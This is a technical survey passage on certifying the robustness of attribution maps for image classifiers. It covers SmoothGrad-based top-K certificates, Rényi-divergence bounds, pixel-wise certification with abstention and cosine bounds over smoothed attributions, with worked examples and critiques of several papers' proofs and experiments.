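To turn this into a guarantee for the top K, sort the smoothed scores and write h̄[i] for the i-th largest. The certificate R^cert is the largest i, up to K, for which

L(h̄[i]) ≥ h̄[2K − i].

At least that many of the original top K features then remain in the top K.

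Suppose K = 3, 2ρ/σ = 0.5, and the scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. For i = 3, the test compares the floor of the third score with the third score itself, and fails. For i = 2, it compares the floor of the second score, 0.90, with the fourth score, 0.55. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the floor is Φ(0.78), or about 0.78. This is well above 0.55, so two of the top three features are certain to stay. The third may not, because its score can fall from 0.60 to 0.50 while the fourth rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

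The index 2K − i comes from a counting argument. Suppose fewer than two of the top three stayed. At least two newcomers would then have entered from fourth, fifth and sixth place, so at least one would have come from fifth or sixth. But the first two features still outrank that newcomer, so they must also be in the new top three, which contradicts the assumption. The argument only needs a comparison with the fifth score, so the published rule is one place stricter than necessary. This extra strictness is also why the rule can never certify all K features for a positive ρ, because at i = K it requires a score to be no higher than its own floor. For the tens of thousands of features in an image, one place makes no practical difference.

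For large K, the certificate guarantees how many features stay without identifying them, a gap that the per-pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues fill.

### The cost of a finite sample

With only q noisy copies, each score comes with a sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error, and the limit must hold for all n features at once. With confidence p, every score is within

c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) )

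of its true average. Levine and colleagues subtract c twice, once for each of the two scores in the comparison:

L̂(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c.

The original SmoothGrad work suggests 50 noisy copies. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 features and 95% confidence, this gives a c of 0.395. The certificate can then separate two scores only if they differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for a tiny perturbation. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031. In the six-feature example, an error of 0.031 lowers the floor for the score of 0.90 from 0.78 to 0.70, which still certifies two features, while an error of 0.395 pushes the floor below zero.

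The number of features, n, matters much less than the number of samples, because n appears inside a logarithm. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The finite-sample guarantee compares the map the engineer computed at x with the exact averages at nearby inputs. Recomputing the map at a nearby input from a finite sample adds a second sampling error, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

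### Why plain SmoothGrad fails and how sparsification helps

Even with 8,192 copies, plain SmoothGrad certified almost nothing. To apply their theorem, Levine and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient entry and divided it by the largest entry in the map, so that the top feature scores 1. A few very large entries probably push the other scores close to zero. If the largest entry is 100 times the typical one, a typical feature scores 0.01, which is less than the sampling error alone. Squaring the entries, as a variant called Quadratic SmoothGrad does, makes these differences larger. The variant's best certificate on ImageNet was 0.00023 of K, or about 7 features out of some 30,000.

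Sparsified SmoothGrad discards the magnitudes of the scores before averaging. In each noisy copy, it sets the largest fraction τ of the scores to 1 and the rest to 0. A feature's smoothed score is then the share of noisy copies in which its score was set to 1. With τ = 0.1, a feature that is always just inside the top 10% gets a smoothed score of 1, however small its gradient is compared with the largest. A feature that is always just outside gets 0, even if its gradient is almost the same size as that of the feature just inside.

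Results from Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad, a milder version, support this explanation. The method keeps the intermediate values but can cap the largest entries at 1. Without the cap, its certificates guaranteed almost nothing. Capping only the top 1% of entries produced certificates nearly as good as those of full sparsification.

Sparsification also yields a guarantee for individual features. If a feature is within the top τn in at least half of the noisy copies, its smoothed score is at least one half. The scores of all features add up to τn, so fewer than τn/L̂(½) features can score above L̂(½), the floor for a score of one half. That number limits the feature's rank after any allowed change. For τ = 0.1, σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, such a feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 31% of the image. With unlimited samples and a vanishingly small perturbation, the guarantee improves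 to the top 20%.

### What the ImageNet certificates cover

Levine and colleagues tested their certificate on 64 ImageNet validation images with a pre-trained ResNet-50, using K = 0.2n and ρ = 0.03. They plotted the overlap that 60% of the images reached or exceeded, for several values of τ and several noise levels. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful certificates at this scale, but scaled SmoothGrad did not. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the plotted overlap runs from the 48th to the 72nd percentile of the images.

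The perturbations are tiny. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of l2 size 0.03 can change 58 of the 150,528 values by one step each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by eight steps, by comparison, has an l2 size of about 12. More favourable scores would not close this gap, because even if the leading features scored exactly 1 and all others exactly 0, the error term for 8,192 copies would limit the radius to about 1.9σ, or 0.37 at σ = 0.2.

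Attacks suggest that the maps are more stable than the certificates can prove. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Levine and colleagues attacked the relaxed version of their method, because the attack needs gradients and full sparsification doesn't provide them. The top features survived much better than with SmoothGrad. Quadratic SmoothGrad did about as well even though its certificates guarantee almost nothing, so a low certificate doesn't establish that an explainer is fragile.

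Training a network to resist attacks on its predictions does little to protect its explanations. Levine and colleagues attacked the gradient maps of such a network on handwritten digits from MNIST. On average, 58.5% of the top features remained among the top features after the attack, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. Training directly against attacks on the maps raised this share above 80%, but without a certificate.

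### Tighter bounds from Rényi differential privacy

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the all-or-nothing vote with graded points. In each noisy copy, the highest-ranked feature receives the most points, the next slightly fewer, and so on, and the points add up to 1. The average map m also adds up to 1, so it has the form of a probability distribution.

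This allows the use of Rényi divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions P and Q apart:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1))·ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α], for α > 1.

For Gaussian noise, the clouds of noisy copies around two inputs an l2 distance L apart have a divergence of αL²/(2σ²). Turning noisy images into points can't increase it, so the two average maps differ by no more than that. The remaining step is to calculate the smallest divergence that would break the promise about the top K:

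ε_robust = −ln( 2k₀·M + Σ_{i∉S} mᵢ ), with M = ( (1/(2k₀))·Σ_{i∈S} mᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α)).

Here k₀ is the number of features that would have to leave the top K to break the promise, and S contains the last k₀ features inside the top K and the first k₀ outside. M is a kind of average of the scores in S (for α = 2, the harmonic mean). The formula reflects the attacker's cheapest strategy, which is to level the scores around the boundary until they tie. The guarantee holds for changes up to

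L = σ·√(2ε_robust/α),

and the engineer can choose the α that gives the largest L.

The reported gains come from tests on VOC2007 photographs, using a VGG-16 network and l∞ attacks. With 50 noisy copies, the graded maps kept about 10% more of their top features than Sparsified SmoothGrad. The advantage grew when limited computation allowed fewer copies. The overlap was 65.7% for the graded maps versus 57.0% for Sparsified SmoothGrad with 30 copies, and 60.8% versus 47.7% with 15. With five, the graded maps kept more than twice as many top features. Ties probably account for part of this, since averaging five all-or-nothing maps can give a feature only six different scores. Liu and colleagues also found that the graded maps matched the annotated objects better. But they designed the attack against the plain gradient and transferred it to both smoothed methods, so an attack aimed at the smoothed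 maps could do more damage.

The theoretical gain is less secure. For l∞ changes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the reported certificates guarantee overlaps of 67%, 51% and 27%. Yet a change of 0.03 in every value of a standard VGG-16 input has an l2 length of about 11.6, which is 116 times the noise level of 0.1 used in the paper. The noise distributions around the original and changed images would hardly overlap. An explainer could therefore return one map throughout the first distribution and a completely different one throughout the second, and no proof that treats the explainer as a black box can rule this out. The derivation appears to go wrong by applying the divergence for a single coordinate to a whole image, when it should add the divergences of all the coordinates.

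The l2 formula doesn't have this problem, but it isn't always tighter than the certificate of Levine and colleagues. For the six scores in the worked example, it guarantees two of the top three up to about 0.32σ, while the floor function does so up to 0.58σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise obtained larger radii for classifiers than earlier proofs based on differential privacy and information theory did.

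### Widening the gaps by training

All these certificates depend on gaps between scores. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train the network to have larger ones. They measure the result with ranking thickness, which for features i and j is

Θ(i, j) = E[ ∫₀¹ (Aᵢ(x(t)) − Aⱼ(x(t))) dt ].

Here x(t) runs in a straight line from x to a neighbour x′, and the expectation is over neighbours. The thickness is therefore the average lead of feature i over feature j around the input. The thickness for the top k is the average of this value over all k(n − k) pairs of one feature in the top k and one outside it.

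Calculating this during training would take too long, so Chen and colleagues derive a substitute. They state that the thickness is at least

Aᵢ(x) − Aⱼ(x) − (ε/2)·‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖₂,

where Hᵢ is the gradient of the i-th score and ε the largest allowed change. Their training method, R2ET, accordingly rewards large gaps and penalises curvature. The expression uses derivatives only at x, so it is an approximation and can overstate the thickness. If the lead were 1 − s² at a distance s from x, the expression would give 1, while the true average would be lower.

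Chen and colleagues tested seven datasets with an attack designed to push top features out of the top k. Compared with ordinary training, the best version of R2ET raised the top-k overlap from 59.0% to 85.7% on MNIST, from 66.5% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 45.5% to 71.6% on ADHD, a graph dataset. However, on the Bank dataset, the full method reached 80.4%, below the 83.0% of ordinary training, while a version without the curvature penalty reached 100%. On COMPAS, replacing ReLU with softplus beat every version of R2ET.

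Thickness does not certify the worst case, despite the word "provable" in the paper's title. If feature i leads another feature by 0.5 in 90% of the neighbourhood and trails it by 0.5 in the rest, the thickness is 0.4, but an attacker can still reverse their order. Thickness is useful as a predictor because it correlated much better than curvature with the number of steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), a later paper on the same method, calls it a strong indicator of the stability of the top features.

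### The guarantee covers the smoothed map

The certificates of Levine, Liu and their colleagues cover only the averaged map, not the original. In the alarm example, smoothing prevents the sudden jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it also changes the attribution from one sensor being solely responsible to both mattering almost equally.

If an engineer smooths only the explainer, the original network still makes the prediction, but the explanation is an average over noisy inputs that nobody submitted. Cohen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the smoothed classifier to make the predictions. At σ = 0.2, the noise in an ImageNet picture has a typical l2 length of about 78, some 2,600 times the certified change of 0.03. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network trained on clean images never sees such noisy inputs in training and may misclassify them, so they trained theirs with noise.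 Levine and colleagues instead explained a standard pre-trained ResNet-50.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's attributions as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient, but much clearer. Some of the noise pushes pixel values outside the valid range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as a source of additional noise in the maps. The noisy copies can be clipped back into range without invalidating the certificate, because the clipping can count as part of the explainer. However, adjusting the noise level to each input invalidates the certificate, because the proof requires the same noise at x and x′.

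*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages signed gradients, so a feature that raises the output in half of the noisy copies and lowers it in the other half can average out to near zero. In Sparsified SmoothGrad, Levine and colleagues take absolute values first, so the same feature can rank near the top. The method then discards the gradients' magnitudes. A score of 0.9 means that the feature ranked among the top features in 90% of the noisy copies, even if it could have a tenth of the influence of its neighbour.

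## Certifying an attribution map pixel by pixel

A guaranteed top-K overlap gives only the number of pixels that stay in the top K, but a doctor reading a heat map wants to know which ones. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Anani and colleagues presented a method that certifies each pixel as staying important or staying unimportant, or abstains. They treat the attribution map as a segmentation, an image in which every pixel has a class label such as "road" or "pedestrian", because certifiers for segmentation already existed.

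### From scores to votes

The procedure works with any explainer. It ranks the pixels by score, labels the top K% with 1 and labels the rest 0. It then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image, runs the explainer again, relabels the pixels, and repeats this many times. Each noisy copy casts one vote on each pixel. If pᵢ is the probability that pixel i receives a 1, the pixel's smoothed label is

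1 if pᵢ > τ, 0 if 1 − pᵢ > τ, and ⊘ (abstention) otherwise,

where τ is a threshold of at least 0.5.

The share of votes for 1 is the same smoothed score that Sparsified SmoothGrad uses. The difference is that each pixel now has to beat a fixed threshold instead of another pixel's score. By the flat-boundary argument for randomized smoothing, a change of l2 size ρ can lower a probability of τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ρ/σ) at worst. The label keeps its majority as long as ρ stays below

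R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ).

Anani and colleagues use σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75 by default. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, every certified pixel in the map has a radius of 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

In the two-sensor alarm, with readings of 1.00 and 0.80, noise of 0.1 and K = 50%, sensor 1 receives a 1 in 92% of noisy copies. The procedure certifies sensor 1 as important and sensor 2 as unimportant, with a radius of 0.067. The true radius is 0.14, but the formula uses the 75% threshold instead of the actual 92%. With readings of 1.00 and 0.99, sensor 1 receives a 1 in only 53% of noisy copies, which is below the threshold, so the procedure abstains on both sensors.

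The option to abstain on unstable pixels comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021). If each pixel were instead certified separately and the smallest radius reported, one unstable pixel could make the certificate useless for the whole image. On street scenes of about two million pixels each, the method with abstention reached a certified pixel accuracy of 88% at a radius of 0.17, while abstaining on 11% of the pixels. Abstention matters even more for attribution maps, because some pixels nearly always rank close to the K% cut-off.

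The proof guarantees only that a pixel's majority label stays the same within the radius. A pixel's probability of label 1 can fall from just above 0.75 to just above 0.50 at the edge of the radius. Its majority label is still 1, but the certifier would abstain on the changed image. Fischer and colleagues state in their theorem that the thresholded output stays the same, which is more than the proof supports. A certified pixel therefore can't switch from important to unimportant within the radius, but it can become an abstention. The share of certified pixels can also change there, although Anani and colleagues describe their scores as constant within the radius.

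### Testing 50,176 pixels at once

The certifier cannot compute pᵢ exactly, so it estimates it from noisy copies, 100 per image in the main experiments. The procedure of Fischer and colleagues uses a first batch of copies to pick the label to test for each pixel and a separate batch to test it, because using the same votes for both would bias the result. The test calculates how likely the observed votes would be if the label's true probability were only 0.75. For a single pixel, 89 matching votes out of 100 are enough, because the chance of getting at least 89 would then be about 0.0004, below the permitted error rate α of 0.001.

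A picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 such tests. If every pixel had a true probability of exactly 0.75, a requirement of 89 votes would wrongly certify about 20 of them. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing α by the number of tests:

0.001 / 50,176 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁸.

To be certified, a pixel must keep its label in at least 96 of the 100 copies. The probability of 96 or more matching votes by luck is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, low enough that the chance of any wrongly certified pixel in the map is at most 0.1%, even though neighbouring pixels tend to get similar votes. For 95 or more, the probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high to guarantee this.

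The Holm correction is less strict. It tests the pixels in order from the strongest evidence to the weakest, and at each step divides α by the number of pixels not yet tested. The gain is small with these settings, because the requirement falls to 95 votes only after 83% of the pixels have passed with 96 or more.

Anani and colleagues don't name the correction they used. They refer to the sampling procedure of Fischer and colleagues, which works with either correction, though Fischer and colleagues used Holm for their main segmentation results. Anani, Lorenz and the same two colleagues had already followed a similar procedure in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024). It also tests all pixels together and keeps the probability of wrongly certifying any pixel at or below α. Either correction requires 96 votes for any map with fewer than 83%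 of its pixels certified.

The requirement of 96 of 100 votes is far above the 75% in the definition. A pixel that truly keeps its label in 90% of noisy copies qualifies for a certificate, but it has only a 2% chance of reaching 96 votes. That chance rises to 44% for a pixel that keeps its label in 95% of copies, and to 82% for one that keeps it in 97%. Many abstentions may therefore be due to the small sample rather than an unstable explanation. With 1,000 copies, the requirement would fall to about 82% of the votes, and the pixel at 90% would almost certainly pass.

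With 100 copies, this method can prove much more than the certificate of Levine and colleagues could, which used 8,192. Their certificate relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the same error whether the votes are split or unanimous. For 100 copies and 50,176 pixels, that error is about 0.30, so even a unanimous vote would only prove a probability of at least 0.70. The binomial test used here accounts for how unlikely near-unanimous votes are when the true probability is 0.75.

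The sample size also limits τ. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every explainer because 100 copies were too few. A label with a true probability of 0.95 gets all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, which already exceeds the 0.1% chance of error allowed for a single pixel. With the Bonferroni correction, 100 copies can't certify any pixel at a threshold above 0.837, and a threshold of 0.95 needs at least 346 copies. Fischer and colleagues saw a similar collapse with 300 copies when τ rose above 0.92.

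### How the experiments scored explainers

Anani and colleagues compared twelve explainers on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 validation images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 both classified with high confidence. Certification rates might well be lower on images classified with less confidence.

Each explainer was applied at two places in the network. At the input layer, it scores the pixels directly. At the final layer, it scores the last spatial feature map, and the software enlarges the result to the size of the image. In ResNet-18, that feature map is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so the 50,176 labels in a final-layer map come from 49 scores. The scores of neighbouring pixels therefore change together, which makes the map coarser and usually steadier.

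The stability measure is the share of pixels that receive a 1 or a 0 instead of an abstention. It depends heavily on K. Suppose an explainer ranks the pixels at random for every noisy copy. At K = 50%, each pixel receives a 1 half of the time, and almost none are certified. At K = 5%, each pixel receives a 0 in 95% of copies. If certification requires 96 votes, about 44% of the map would be certified unimportant, and with enough copies the whole map would be. High certification at a low K is therefore weak evidence of stability unless many of the certified pixels are 1s.

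The certified grid pointing game measures whether the stable pixels are in the right place. The researchers join four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid of 448 by 448 pixels and explain the network's score for one of those classes. The result is

certified 1s in the target image / certified 1s in the whole grid.

The score expected by chance is 0.25, and a perfect score is 1. The evaluation used 100 grids for each explainer. A grid has four times as many pixels as a single image, so the Bonferroni correction raises the number of votes required to 97.

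The grid's geometry also limits this score, because the target image covers only a quarter of the area. If an explainer certifies every pixel in the top 50%, at least half of those pixels must lie outside the target, so its score can't exceed 0.50. If it certifies all the top pixels at K = 30%, the limit is 0.83, and a perfect score is possible only at K = 25% or below. An explainer can score above 0.50 at K = 50% only by abstaining on pixels outside the target, or by abstaining on almost everything.

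The third measure is a deletion score. The researchers blank out the pixels with a certified 1, first those in the top 10%, then the top 30% and 50%, and record the network's confidence in the original class after each step. A steep fall suggests that the network was using those pixels. But the score doesn't correct for differences in how many pixels explainers certify. The first step blanks out about 4,000 pixels for an explainer that certifies 8% of an image as important, but about 50 for one that certifies 0.1%.

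### RISE and LRP lead at the input layer

The paper shows these results in charts without printed values, so they are better for ranking the methods than for comparing exact values. At the input layer of ResNet-18, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels at all three radii tested (0.10, 0.17 and 0.22), and LRP came second. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant that keeps only positive gradients), integrated gradients and input × gradient all had close to 0% of their pixels certified. Anani and colleagues attribute this to some of these methods' dependence on the size of the input values. That explanation fits integrated gradients and input × gradient, which multiply by the input, but not the plain gradient, whose rankings were already sensitive to random noise in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues.

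RISE probably benefits from its coarseness as well as from its averaging. In this set-up it uses 6,000 masks, each drawn on a 6 by 6 grid and enlarged to the size of the image, so the map can't contain much fine detail for noise to disturb. Anani and colleagues credit the random masks, because Occlusion, which slides a fixed window over the image, certified far fewer pixels at the input layer. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of random placement from that of coarse masks. RISE also takes a lot of computation, because certifying one map with 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 evaluations of the network.

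LRP gives much finer maps. In one example, a certified map of a fish covers the whole animal at K = 50% and narrows to the eye at K = 5%. In nearly all the convolutional layers, the version tested passes relevance only along positive contributions. This may contribute to its stability, and other versions of LRP could do worse. Anani and colleagues didn't run LRP on the vision transformer, so LRP's lead applies only to the four convolutional networks. RISE also did well on the transformer.

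In the grid pointing game, RISE, LRP and Occlusion came close to a perfect score at the input layer with K = 10%. At K = 50% and a radius of 0.10, the plain gradient scored best among the methods that work backward through the network, ahead of LRP. Almost none of its pixels were certified, but the few that were tended to be in the right image. Several explainers scored higher on certified pixels than on their original maps, probably because the certifier discarded misplaced evidence. Localisation scores should therefore be reported with the share of pixels certified.

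Deleting certified pixels at the input layer also reduced confidence most steeply for RISE and LRP. Part of this difference arises because most gradient methods had almost no certified pixels to delete.

Grad-CAM and the other activation methods scored below chance at the input layer, where they lack the high-level feature maps they were built for. They did much better at the final layer of the convolutional networks, where CAM and Grad-CAM came close to perfect localisation with K = 10%. On the transformer, activation methods were less stable, and RISE kept the best balance between stability and localisation.

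Larger radii reduced the share of certified pixels for most explainers. With τ fixed, R increases only with the noise level σ. A radius of 0.22 requires σ = 0.33, so the explainer's pixel ranking has to remain stable on much noisier images.

### The most stable maps localise at chance

At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates, although almost none of their pixels could be certified at the input. On ResNet-18, increasing the noise hardly changed their rates. In the grid pointing game, however, their certified pixels were no better than chance at showing which of the four images contained the class.

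Anani and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map. With these networks, max-pooling causes both explainers to produce an almost constant, grid-like pattern that barely depends on the picture, so noise barely changes it.

In the even more extreme example maps in the paper's appendix, made at K = 50%, every pixel is certified as belonging to the bottom half. A ranking without ties can't produce that result, because it puts half of the pixels in the top half of every noisy copy. Ties are the likely cause. If the software labels a pixel 1 only when its score exceeds the cut-off, a constant map contains no 1s, and every pixel receives a 0 in all 100 copies. Every pixel is then certified, but the certificates don't show which pixels matter more. The localisation formula gives 0/0 for such a map, and its definition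 doesn't assign a value to that case.

The deletion score did not detect the problem. Removing the certified pixels of these two explainers made the network's confidence fall steeply, which normally counts as a sign of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suspect that blanking out pixels in a regular grid damages the picture so much that the network fails whether or not those pixels mattered. They write in a lay summary that the method "shows which parts of an image truly matter", but their results for these two explainers contradict that, since an attribution can be stable without being correct.

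### What a radius of 0.10 means for an image

The size of the guarantee depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper doesn't state. Work on randomized smoothing usually puts them between 0 and 1, so one grey level in an ordinary image file is 1/255. On that scale, an attacker who uses the whole radius on a single colour value can change it by about 26 grey levels. Spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, the same radius allows a change of about 0.07 grey levels each, which is too small for such a file to store. If each change is one whole grey level, the attacker can change about 665 colour values, enough to brighten a 14 by 14 pixel patch by one level.

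Random noise of one grey level per colour value has an l2 size of about 1.5, fifteen times the radius. Rounding a picture to whole grey levels moves it by about 0.44, more than four times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover the difference between a camera's unrounded measurements and the file it saves.

At σ = 0.15, the noise that produces the votes has a total l2 size of 58, about 575 times the certified radius. It moves a typical colour value by 38 grey levels.

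The guarantee is even smaller if the researchers added the noise after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which divides each colour channel by about 0.23. The radius of 0.10 would then be about 0.023 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about six grey levels on a single colour value.

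## Bounding how far the whole attribution can move

A certificate can treat all the scores as a single vector, A(x), rather than certifying features or pixels one at a time. It limits the distance or the angle between A(x) and A(x + δ) for every change δ up to size ε. Researchers have published at least three such bounds, but only one, for explainers that remove features, is sound as stated for ordinary networks.

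### A bound from the local slope

Wang and Kong, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2023, extend the Hessian approximation for a small change δ from the plain gradient to other gradient-based attributions:

A(x + δ) ≈ A(x) + Jδ,

where the matrix J records how fast each score changes with each feature. For the plain gradient, J is the Hessian. Its largest singular value, ξ, is the greatest factor by which J can lengthen a vector. If A is exactly linear within a distance ε of x, then

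‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖₂ ≤ ξε,

and an attacker reaches this limit by moving along the direction that J stretches most.

An attacker usually also has to keep the predicted class unchanged, but this doesn't lower the limit. A linear attribution changes by the same amount under −δ as under δ, and if the boundary with the runner-up class is straight, at least one of the two perturbations keeps the input on its original side.

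For l∞ changes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even in the linear approximation, so no known method does it efficiently for large inputs. Wang and Kong instead bound the worst case from above by √d·ξε, where d is the number of features, and by ε√(Σ|Pᵢⱼ|), where P = JJᵀ. They find the second bound tighter because the diagonal entries of P dominate in practice.

The matrix J has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 22.7 billion for a standard ImageNet image. An engineer can estimate ξ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by J, without storing the matrix, but the tighter l∞ limit needs every entry of P. In their next paper, Wang and Kong call this approach intractable for larger images on modern networks.

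Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus, because the bound for the plain gradient would otherwise be zero. Even then, the bound uses the slope only at x and can miss a sharp bend nearby. Take a smooth version of the two-sensor alarm,

f = (1/β)·ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂)), with β = 50.

At readings of 1.00 and 0.80, the gradient is almost exactly (1, 0) and ξ is 0.0045, so the bound for ε = 0.2 is 0.0009. But an attacker limited to that ε can change the readings to 0.86 and 0.94, where the gradient is about (0.02, 0.98). This moves the attribution by 1.39, about 1,500 times the bound.

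Wang and Kong add a correction for such cases. They move the input by ε along the most-stretched direction, measure how far the attribution moves, and raise the bound if that distance exceeds it. However, the input can move either way along this direction, and the formula tests only one. In the alarm example, moving one way reveals the full change, while moving the other way pushes the readings further apart and leaves the bound at 0.0009.

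The l2 experiments covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using networks trained to resist attacks on their predictions or attributions. Up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions on the first two datasets, and at most 0.42% on CIFAR-10, lay outside ξε. All of them lay within the corrected bound. These networks are probably smoother than ordinary ones, which favours the approximation. Other researchers had also designed the l2 attack to change predictions, so an attack aimed at the attributions might have found more violations. The method gives a useful estimate for smooth networks, but a sound bound would need the largest ξ anywhere in the ball.

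### Averaging over a ball

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, dropped the assumption of linearity. They average the attribution over all points within a distance r of the input, where Gaussian smoothing would use a cloud without an edge. The result is

h(x) = the average of A(z) over the ball of radius r around x.

If the input moves from x to x′, a distance of at most ε, the ball moves with it. As with Gaussian noise, the two averages can differ only where the weights differ, which here means outside the overlap of the old and new balls. Let V_S be the volume of one ball and V_U the volume of the regions that belong to only one of the two. If no attribution vector is longer than M, the distance a between the averages satisfies

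a = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ M·V_U/V_S.

This step is correct and requires no knowledge of the network beyond M. From it, Wang and Kong derive a lower limit on the cosine similarity:

cos(h(x), h(x′)) ≥ T = ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²V_U²/V_S²).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The best case for the formula is M = ‖h(x)‖, because an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. The last column of the table shows the lowest cosine that a shift of length M·V_U/V_S can produce.

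| Radius r of the ball | V_U/V_S | Stated bound T | Lowest possible cosine for a shift of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10ε | 1.99 | 0.45 | No guarantee |
| 50ε | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 100ε | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 200ε | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At r = 10ε the balls hardly overlap, although their centres are only a twentieth of a diameter apart. As in the 1,000-dimensional example, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so even a small shift moves most of it out of the overlap. For large r, V_U/V_S is about 0.80·ε√d/r, so the radius must grow with the square root of the number of features. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so it needs a radius seven times as large. Gaussian noise with σ = r/√d gives the same constant of 0.80, so the uniform ball has no real advantage in high dimensions.

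### An error in the cosine bound

The two cosine columns in the table differ because of a mistake in the proof. A shift of length a can point in any direction. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine is lowest when the shift is at right angles to h(x), which gives T. But a shift that also points partly backward shortens the vector and turns it further. The tips of all the vectors that the shift can reach form a sphere around the tip of h(x), and the largest angle belongs to the line from the origin that just touches this sphere. That line meets the sphere's radius at a right angle, so the lowest cosine is

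√(1 − a²/‖h(x)‖²), if a is smaller than ‖h(x)‖.

This is lower than T whenever a > 0. If a is larger than ‖h(x)‖, the sphere contains the origin and the attribution can reverse completely.

The derivative in the paper's appendix leads to the same result. Apart from a positive denominator and a sign, it factors into

a²·sin θ·(‖h(x)‖·cos θ + a),

where θ is the angle between the shift and h(x). The minimum is at cos θ = −a/‖h(x)‖, and not at cos θ = 0 as the appendix states. Wang and Kong had used the correct conversion from distance to cosine, with its condition on length, in their 2023 paper.

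The theorem itself is false, and a model with one input feature is a counterexample. Its gradient is 1 between −1 and 0, −0.5 between 0 and 1, and −1 between 1 and 2, and r and ε are both 1. The average gradient is 0.25 at x = 0 and −0.75 at x = 1, so the cosine between the two is −1. With M = 1 and V_U/V_S = 1, according to the theorem, the cosine should be at least 0.24.

The theorem would hold if the shift never had a backward component. Wang and Kong don't state this assumption, and it is hard to justify, because if a small change δ shifts a smooth attribution forward, −δ normally shifts it backward. A more practical repair is to require non-negative scores, for example by taking absolute values before averaging. The attributions in the two non-overlapping regions then can't point in opposite directions, which lowers the limit on a by a factor of √2. T is then valid if M·V_U/V_S is no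 larger than ‖h(x)‖. But Wang and Kong use signed scores to define both explainers they test.

The table's best case, M = ‖h(x)‖, requires every attribution in the original ball to be identical. Given that, the lowest possible cosine rises to 0.69 at r = 50ε and 0.96 at r = 100ε, so T is still wrong at 50ε but valid at 100ε.

### What the three datasets show

Wang and Kong tested their method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using integrated gradients for the certificates. For changes of size 0.5 on MNIST, an ordinary network's T rose from 0.30 at r = 0.5 to 0.51 at r = 3.5. T reached 0.64 for a network trained to protect its attributions. On ImageNet, T was between 0.26 and 0.30, and each certificate took about 15 seconds.

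None of these figures is a valid guarantee. Suppose the attribution is h(x) inside the original ball and −h(x) outside it. If more than half of the new ball lies outside the original one, the average attribution reverses sign. No proof based only on M and ‖h(x)‖ can rule this out, so any guarantee for signed scores needs a radius above about 21ε on MNIST, 41ε on CIFAR-10 and 288ε on ImageNet. The radii in the reported tests of T on MNIST and ImageNet are at most 7ε.

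In a separate calculation for ImageNet, Wang and Kong give 74.6 as the radius needed to guarantee a cosine of 0.9 against changes of size ε = 0.5. That is 149ε, about half the 288ε needed for any guarantee. At ε = 0.5, 288ε is 144. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that length changes a typical colour value by about 95 grey levels.

Some of the MNIST figures are also higher than the paper's own formula allows. At r = 7ε, any valid M gives a T of at most 0.46, but all three reported values are above 0.50. Either M or the volume ratio must have been too small. One possible cause is that Wang and Kong treat integrated gradients as well bounded because the scores add up to the model's output. A limit on the sum doesn't limit the length of the vector, since scores of 50 and −49 add up to 1 but form a vector of length 70.

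Wang and Kong ran 200,000 attacks for each MNIST setting and found no cosine below T. This is evidence that the smoothed maps resist that attack, but the one-feature example shows that the search can't establish the theorem.

Smoothing had mixed effects on stability under attack. On CIFAR-10, smoothing over a ball of radius 0.5 raised the rank correlation between original and attacked integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network. For two of the three networks with protective training, it lowered the correlation by about 0.05. The smoothed maps highlighted the correct part of an image grid about as often as the originals.
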